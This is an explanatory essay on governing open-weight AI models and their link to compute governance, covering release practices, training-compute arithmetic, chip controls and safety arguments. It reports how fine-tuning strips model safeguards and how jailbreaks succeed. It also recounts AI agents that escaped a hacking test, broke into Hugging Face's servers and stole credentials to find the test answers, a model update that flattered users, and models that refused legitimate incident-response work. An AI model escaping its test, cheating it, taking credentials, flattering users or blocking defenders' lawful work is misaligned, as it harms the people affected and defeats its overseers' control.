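# Governing Open-Weight AI Models and the Link to Compute Governance

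## Open weights, closed weights and training compute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China publish such models, as do Nvidia and Amazon in the United States. The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Governments disagree about whether to restrict these releases. The question usually comes up together with controls on computing power, because building a capable model takes thousands of specialised chips, and running a large one also takes many.

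### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them in a fixed order. The program takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes how likely each possible next token is. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of tokens, until the predictions are good. A model's knowledge, the languages it handles and the requests it refuses all depend on its weights.

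The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send text to those servers through a website or an application programming interface (API), so the developer can watch the traffic, block a customer or switch the model off. The user of an open-weight model has the weights and can run the model on any machine big enough, out of the developer's sight. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a closed model to a helper whose every interaction the company controls, and an open-weight model to one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with." Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall the weights later, since anyone who has a copy can make more.

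Open-source AI is a stricter category. In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code from which the program is built. The Open Source Initiative, the body that keeps the standard definition, extended the idea to AI in 2024. Its definition asks for the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any well-known model meets this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe. (Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, so it had no motive to find them wanting.)

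Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The American research institute Ai2 (2026) also publishes its datasets with its models. An outsider who has only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on. Companies and newspapers often call both fully open and weights-only models "open source".

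### The steps between open and closed

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that are free to download under a range of licences. A hosted model that any paying customer can use lies somewhere in the middle.

As an intermediate step, a developer can give access only to vetted users, either by limiting a hosted model to approved customers or by sharing the weights with approved researchers. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A company can cut off a hosted customer's access, but it can't do this to someone who already has the weights.

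Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest that November, watching for misuse in between. Developers now more often stage a release by selling access first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights for later that month, as Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported at the time. The research firm RedMonk has tracked these delays, and @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises its analysis in Japanese. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1, and never released those of a later model, Behemoth. RedMonk finds that the delays have grown longer overall and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety review towards business.

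The most permissive common licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow nearly any use, including commercial use and redistribution. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, looked at 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters and found that 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Some of the largest models have stricter terms. According to @IT, Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0 but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, and Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The French company Mistral released Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence with an exception based on revenue, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

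It is unclear how much licences restrain users. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as a sign of weak enforcement. Lawyers have also not settled whether copyright covers weights.

### Who publishes open models, and who uses them

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag is the number of days between a publicly available closed model first matching an open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, was 64 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out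 on December 1. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lags could be longer.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Hugging Face's autumn report, which 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) summarises in Chinese, gives a lag of two to five months.

After Moonshot, the main Chinese developers of open-weight models are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, Tencent and Meituan. In the United States, open-weight models come from Nvidia (Nemotron), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss) and the start-up Thinking Machines (Inkling). Meta, whose Llama models dominated the field in 2024, kept its later Muse Spark model closed but released a new open model in the summer of 2026. Mistral is the main European developer.

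Use is harder to measure, because an open model can run anywhere and nobody sees all of it. The usual measure is downloads from Hugging Face, which now hosts more than 3 million public models. A China Daily article from August, reprinted by CCPIT, reports about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models there in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba also claims more than 3 billion downloads of its models. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says these came within six months, but China Daily describes them as a running total across all platforms, which fits the Hugging Face figure better. China's industry ministry counts over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报).

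The most careful count, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), covers only about 1,500 mainstream open language models, sorted by the developer's home country. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models had 723 million and European models had 163 million. Qwen was the base for 69% of the new modified versions that people uploaded in February 2026.

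A "download" here is any request to the server that holds the file. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds one download each time, while a company that copies the file once and serves a million customers from it adds only one in total. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A download ranking is therefore weak evidence of who uses the large models near the frontier.

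For those, traffic is a better guide. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of hosted models, open and closed, and publishes how many tokens each handles. Eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, citing CNBC, reports that Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of OpenRouter's tokens and American ones for 19% in the latest week tracked as of December 3.

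But OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, and many of them choose on price. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on the marketplace between May and September 2025. By contrast, American models lead among the general public, with 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also reported by UA.News.

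### Three uses of compute

In this field, compute means arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model uses compute when its developer trains it, when somebody fine-tunes it, and whenever anyone runs it, and different people may pay for each of these.

Training is by far the largest single job. A standard estimate for language models needs only two quantities:

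C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which takes 2N operations per token. The backward pass then calculates from the error how each parameter should change. It involves two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass, which adds 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole training run.

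Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both quantities. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper on the model gives the same total. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, roughly what Meta got from its Nvidia H100s, 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks to perform that many operations.

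N must be the number of *active* parameters. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama. Using all 671 billion parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 18.

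The estimate covers one training run and leaves out all surrounding work, such as failed runs, experiments and the production of artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to show how much such omissions can matter. DeepSeek reported development costs below $6 million, but this figure excluded the cost of its stronger R1 model, from which V3 gained some of its ability through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

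Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for instance to teach it a company's documents or to change which requests it refuses. The same formula applies, with a much smaller D. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens, a generous amount for many purposes, takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/156,000 of the compute used in the original run. Popular shortcuts leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes even less compute. Only someone with the weights can fine-tune a model freely. Customers of a closed model can do so only if the developer offers it as a service, and on the developer's terms.

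Inference, or running the finished model, requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. A single answer uses very little compute next to training, but after some 47 trillion tokens, inference on this model would have used as much as training did. For comparison, Chinese models of all sizes handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026, according to 人民日报. The developer of a closed model supplies or rents the compute for inference. Whoever runs an open model pays for that compute and also needs machines with enough memory to hold the weights.

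Models tend to improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute and data, and large amounts of compute require many physical chips. Compute governance means steering how AI is developed and used by controlling AI chips and data centres, or by knowing who has them and what runs on them. Its tools include export controls on chips, reporting duties for data centres, and laws that regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

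## Why rules on open weights are tied to compute

Most arguments for governing open-weight models together with computing power start from the fact that chips are physical goods few companies can make, while model weights are files that anyone who has them can copy.

### Chips and files

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI chips are a good target for regulation because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because their supply chain is concentrated.

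Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Satellite images probably reveal most of them, though an image can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or doing something else. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever has one can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. They are quantifiable, because an inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how fast they run can work out how much training it could do in a month. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, so a government with leverage over these few companies can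 control access to nearly every new chip.

A trained model is a much worse target. The table gives ratings by Sastry and colleagues, which are judgements and not measurements.

| | Chips | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | High |

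The last column covers trained models in general, including closed ones, and models are harder to control once their weights are published. A company can restrict access to weights on its own servers, but not to a file that is already online. Few organisations could train a frontier model in 2024, which is why concentration is rated "high", but after a release everyone with a copy can supply more copies. Copyright and contracts may still deter a company with a reputation to lose. However, governments have a poor record of holding back information. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

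Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI models won't be enough to prevent the worst harms. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and thieves can steal unpublished weights. A single copy that helps somebody design a pathogen could do damage far out of proportion to its size. They want governments to watch the development of models too, and compute is the easiest part of development to watch.

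### What a release does to the price of a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how a capability spreads when people can use only the models they train themselves. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. The price performance of hardware, f_h, converts the dollars into a number of operations, b. The efficiency of the algorithms, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p, which for a language model means how well it predicts text:

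b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders therefore keep advancing while everyone else reaches the performance levels those spenders had earlier.

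According to the paper, the price performance of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

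Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and that this price also falls by a factor of 3.6 a year. The dates below are only an illustration, because language models may not follow the rate for image classifiers. Each of the three actors has a fixed budget. In the last column, the large developer publishes its weights after six months.

| Actor | Training budget | Can train the capability | Has the capability if there is a release |
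|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $100 million | Now | Now |
| Mid-sized company | $5 million | After 2.4 years | After 6 months |
| Individual | $5,000 | After 7.8 years | After 6 months |

The release saves the company almost two years and the individual more than seven. Both still have to pay for the machines that run the model, but not for training it. The large developer keeps its lead in training, because after 7.8 years its $100 million would buy a run that would cost $2 trillion with today's prices and methods.

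These delays are useful as long as the weights aren't released. The largest spenders usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, so a government that oversees a few companies can learn of a dangerous capability years before most people have access to it. It can use that time to fix vulnerable software or set up screening of synthetic DNA orders. Pilz and colleagues expect this kind of oversight to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Publishing the weights ends the delay immediately, and the developer can't reverse it.

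Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their better algorithms secret. Both practices lengthen the delay before smaller actors catch up. But smaller actors still catch up where extra performance stops being useful, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits.

The example also has only one large developer, and there are now several. Any of them, even one that isn't the leader, can end the delay for everybody by publishing. The 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a better guide to the current length of the delay than the years in the table.

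### Picking out models before release

Compute matters for governing open weights in three ways, which call for different policies. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine before release. Limits on who gets compute become less effective when somebody publishes a model. And once a model is public, the machines that run it are one of the few things regulators can still control.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its planned size and data before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer compute to other measures largely for this reason, since nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release. They propose using compute as a first filter. Models above a set threshold would get a closer look, and tests of their capabilities would then help decide which precautions the developer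 must take. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), also want a threshold to serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

An early signal of risk is more useful for open models than for closed ones. If somebody finds a dangerous capability in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can still update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do neither for copies that people have downloaded, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A test after publication can still warn defenders, but it comes too late to inform the decision to publish.

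A regulator can't tell from the amount of compute whether a developer intends to publish a model's weights, so it has to ask. It also needs authority over the developer. The strongest open models now come from China, and an American testing rule can't by itself make a Chinese company delay a release.

### Getting around limits on chips

When the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, it reduces the number of operations a Chinese developer gets for its money (f_h in the notation of Pilz and colleagues). But somebody who downloads a finished model doesn't have to pay for training, because another developer already has. A government that limits chips but ignores weights may therefore leave an easy way around its own policy.

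The worry that open weights help China get around American chip controls applies more to American releases than to Chinese ones. When a Chinese company publishes a model, China gains no new way around the controls, because the company already had the model. The release may still help others whom a government wants to keep away from large amounts of compute, such as a sanctioned state or a criminal group.

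Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American closed-model developer Anthropic, said in a July 2026 statement that Chinese developers can partly evade the chip controls by distillation. But distillation needs only a model's outputs, so a ban on publishing weights would not stop it.

Downloading a model also does not make up for a shortage of chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, most AI compute already went into running models, and a country with few chips can run few copies. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a country that can run somebody else's model cheaply still lacks the means to train its own.

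Chip controls may also have increased the supply of open weights. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) attributes China's open approach partly to necessity, because the controls forced companies to build cheaper models on weaker hardware, and publishing those models let outside developers improve them. This is an interpretation, and commercial motives could explain much of this behaviour.

### The machines that run a published model

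Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open weights are available to "anyone with access to the needed computing power". That condition is hard to meet for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and need eighteen 80-gigabyte chips to hold them. Few people own that many chips, so most would have to rent them.

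Cloud companies could check who their large customers are and shut down a model that is doing harm, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. Amazon's cloud division set a loose precedent when it stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Gomes would build more of the control into chips, using hardware that allows others to verify what it has been running. Gomes argues that controls on physical equipment have worked reasonably well, while the American attempt to stop exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed, and that weights are more like encryption than centrifuges.

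In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. Her argument may reassure American companies that worry about sending data to China, because they can run a Chinese model on their own machines, but a criminal who owns a server gets the same privacy.

Controlling hardware does little to govern smaller models. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially when the weights are public. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, where cloud companies can't monitor their use. Regulators can then control only the other things a person needs to do harm, such as laboratory equipment. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce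 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, however much compute was used to train it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute tracks danger closely enough to be useful, and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this criticism and lists several ways capability can grow without much training compute: a developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, distil a stronger model, or fine-tune an existing one.

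Specialised models are another problem for compute thresholds. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A similar model for designing pathogens might fall below any threshold meant for general-purpose models.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect sign of risk and compute as an even weaker one, and concludes that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a first filter doesn't have to be precise, because closer tests follow. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that compute and cost may be the "only tenable proxy available" until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. Requiring only that a model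 be registered also does little harm if the model turns out to be safe.

These replies are more convincing for closed models than for open ones, because a developer can still withdraw a closed model that the filter misses. Small specialised models and distilled models are the most likely to get past the filter. They also often need little compute to run, so controls on hardware are unlikely to catch them later.

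Better algorithms also complicate compute-based rules, because they reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Sastry and colleagues argue that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable models will still come from a few developers that spend heavily on compute, and that governments can regulate those developers.

Watching only the largest training runs may be enough if a capability stops being dangerous once better models exist. That might happen in computer security, if defenders can use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with older models exploit them. In biology, though, Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, so watching only the largest runs could miss models that are still dangerous.

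### Whether to decide the two questions separately

Many participants in the American debate want to treat open weights and compute as separate issues. On July 24, 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, published a letter opposing early restrictions on open weights. According to the news site The State of AI, the signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful distillation.

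Anthropic did not sign, but according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei also believes the debate on open weights should be separate from the threat he sees from Chinese AI. He would ban sales of powerful chips to Chinese AI companies and crack down on large-scale distillation. In the Anthropic statement, he calls the open weights of the companies involved "far less relevant" than the backing of an authoritarian state.

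Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei also argues a ban on Chinese open models would do little against malicious users, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he supports tougher controls on the most powerful systems. All these companies have money at stake: Anthropic's models compete with open ones, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents those chips out.

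Whatever the companies' motives, there is a good case for separating chip controls from restrictions on release, because the two policies have different drawbacks. Chip controls reduce manufacturers' sales, block harmless as well as harmful research, and give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually weaken the controls. Restrictions on release burden people who want to run a model privately, adapt it to a neglected language or audit it independently.

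The measures also have different benefits. Stopping an American hospital from using a downloaded model does little for someone worried about Chinese military power, while people who fear home-made pathogens have no particular reason to care which country the model came from. If a government bundles the measures together, it can end up adopting a poorly supported one because the case for the other is strong.

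Rules on open weights and limits on chips can affect each other. Publishing a model's weights can undercut limits on chips, and those limits may have encouraged developers to publish. It makes sense to ask first whether each policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and then how it affects the other.

### Concentration of power

Supporters of open weights want many people to control AI, but compute controls give more power to governments and large companies. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance can be used to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes", and that companies may try to use the rules against their competitors.

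Computing power is very unevenly spread. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the graphics chips that AI uses. For many other countries, downloading a model is the most realistic way to run AI themselves.

Those countries have reason to worry about relying on closed models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers, as Khawam recounts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open weights as a hedge against losing access in this way. If the US government also decides which foreign open models its allies may use, it could take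 away that hedge too. The paper advises keeping lawfully obtained copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them.

One reply is to regulate only industrial-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to large clusters of them would affect very few people. Gomes proposes three limits on controls built into chips: no single government should be able to activate them, auditable logs should record every use, and the rules should expire unless governments renew them.

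Safeguards like these could limit abuse, but they don't remove the conflict between open weights and control over machines. People who download a model can use it independently because nobody else can switch it off. Control over machines works only if somebody can stop the model from running, which would take away that independence. The conflict mostly concerns the largest open models, which need a data centre to run, because a small model on a laptop is largely beyond such control.

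## Safety arguments for and against publishing weights

In July 2026, the two sides of the safety debate set out their positions. The industry letter of July 24, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues for open models. It now has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which also sell access to closed models. Dario Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement for Anthropic.

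Amodei and the signatories agree on a good deal. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and they accept that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". They disagree about whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop and whether broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that the opposite is true in both cases. But he somewhat overstates the signatories' view when he objects to the claim that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop. They wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security."

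The agreement may not last either. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that Amodei's favorable comments cover only harmless models, and that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### No way to recall a model

Nobody disputes that publishing weights is permanent, and two OpenAI models from 2025 show why this matters. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). If somebody had found a similar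 flaw in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the old one.

Safety updates to published models also spread poorly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed case for caution, points out that an ordinary software update usually makes the program work better for its user, while a safety update to a model often removes a capability. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art therefore has a reason to keep the old version, and someone planning a crime has an even stronger reason to keep it.

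The developer of a closed model can also act against misuse without recalling the model. In 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. The developer of an open model would never have seen those conversations. An open model's output is also harder to trace. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a company running a closed model can watermark its output, but people who run an open model themselves can leave the watermarks out.

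Supporters of open weights can reply that permanence makes a mistake last longer but does no harm by itself. If a model is harmless, its users benefit from the fact that nobody can take it away. Hosting sites can also delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though not to determined ones. Running the largest models takes money and skill, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that the risk from them will come mainly from well-resourced actors.

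The need for hardware to run a large model is a weaker barrier to misuse than it seems. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only about $4 an hour to run on rented chips. Today's largest models need far more hardware, but renting enough to run one is still much cheaper than training one, and an attacker may need it only long enough to get a few good answers.

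Irreversibility matters more if developers often judge a model safe and turn out to be wrong. Such mistakes are hard to rule out because users sometimes discover new abilities months after a release. A developer who waits can still publish later. Seger and colleagues therefore concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to release "at least initially". But waiting delays the benefits, and it achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

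### Removing the safeguards

Many of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs an open model can leave such programs out. That leaves only the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, which researchers have known to be weak since 2023.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested an open model, Meta's Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. A very small amount of fine-tuning, costing less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, largely removed both models' safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened them, though less. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren could therefore weaken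 the model's safeguards without meaning to or noticing.

Deliberately removing a model's safeguards used to take time and expertise, but WYSU (2026) reported in May 2026 that it had become far easier in recent months. The Financial Times tested this with Alice, an AI safety group, and The Irish Times also published the article, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The creator of one free program for removing safeguards said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models.

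These tests show that the refusals are gone, but not that the answers are correct or would help someone who already has a search engine and a library. Whether they would help is a question of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already there. The 13 million downloads don't measure misuse either, because novelists and security testers also want models that refuse less. But at least one serious harm is well established. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

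Critics of restrictions answer that closed models have the same weakness. Gomes stresses that the attack by Qi and colleagues also worked on a closed model, and argues that limiting downloads would not fix the underlying problem with fine-tuning. Closed models that nobody has fine-tuned are vulnerable as well. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attempts to get leading models to break their developers' rules, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Thieves could also steal closed weights. According to the report, no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model as easily as from an open one.

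This shows that closed models are not safe, but it doesn't make open and closed models equally risky. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and OpenAI could change its fine-tuning service for every customer. In 2026, the security firm Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and alerted the company. Mindgard had received no answer when CBS News reported the case, but even a quick answer would not have changed the existing copies of the model.

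Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of open models to develop attacks that then worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. This showed that the closed models were vulnerable, but it also alerted the companies behind them to a weakness that a malicious attacker might have found first.

### Attackers and defenders

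The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". An intrusion at Hugging Face earlier that month was an unusually good example of this.

Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agent had done. It first tried leading closed models, which refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the models' safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

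Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave Hugging Face's systems. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a security bulletin from SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends that defenders test their AI tools on real malicious material in advance and keep a local model ready.

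OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the intruder was a group of its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. The models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguards on closed models can themselves create security problems. That seems right, but the case supports open weights less clearly, because the immediate obstacle was the models' refusals, which a developer can relax for people it trusts. OpenAI did so soon afterwards by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument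 against safety measures on hosted models".

A small company may not think to apply for vetted access until an attack is under way, and it would still have to send sensitive data to an outsider. But analysing a log may take less skill than breaking into a server. If so, defenders could do much of their work with open models that are too weak to be dangerous. An open model as capable as OpenAI's prototype would also help defenders, but it would let anyone with enough hardware launch an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

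Defenders can plausibly win in computer security, because a company that finds a vulnerability can usually fix it. The signatories discuss only this kind of attack. Amodei offers a counterexample from biology. He worries that capable models may help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He has in mind Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Giving everyone the same model would not help defenders much, since someone who learns in an afternoon how to make a vaccine still has to test, manufacture and administer it.

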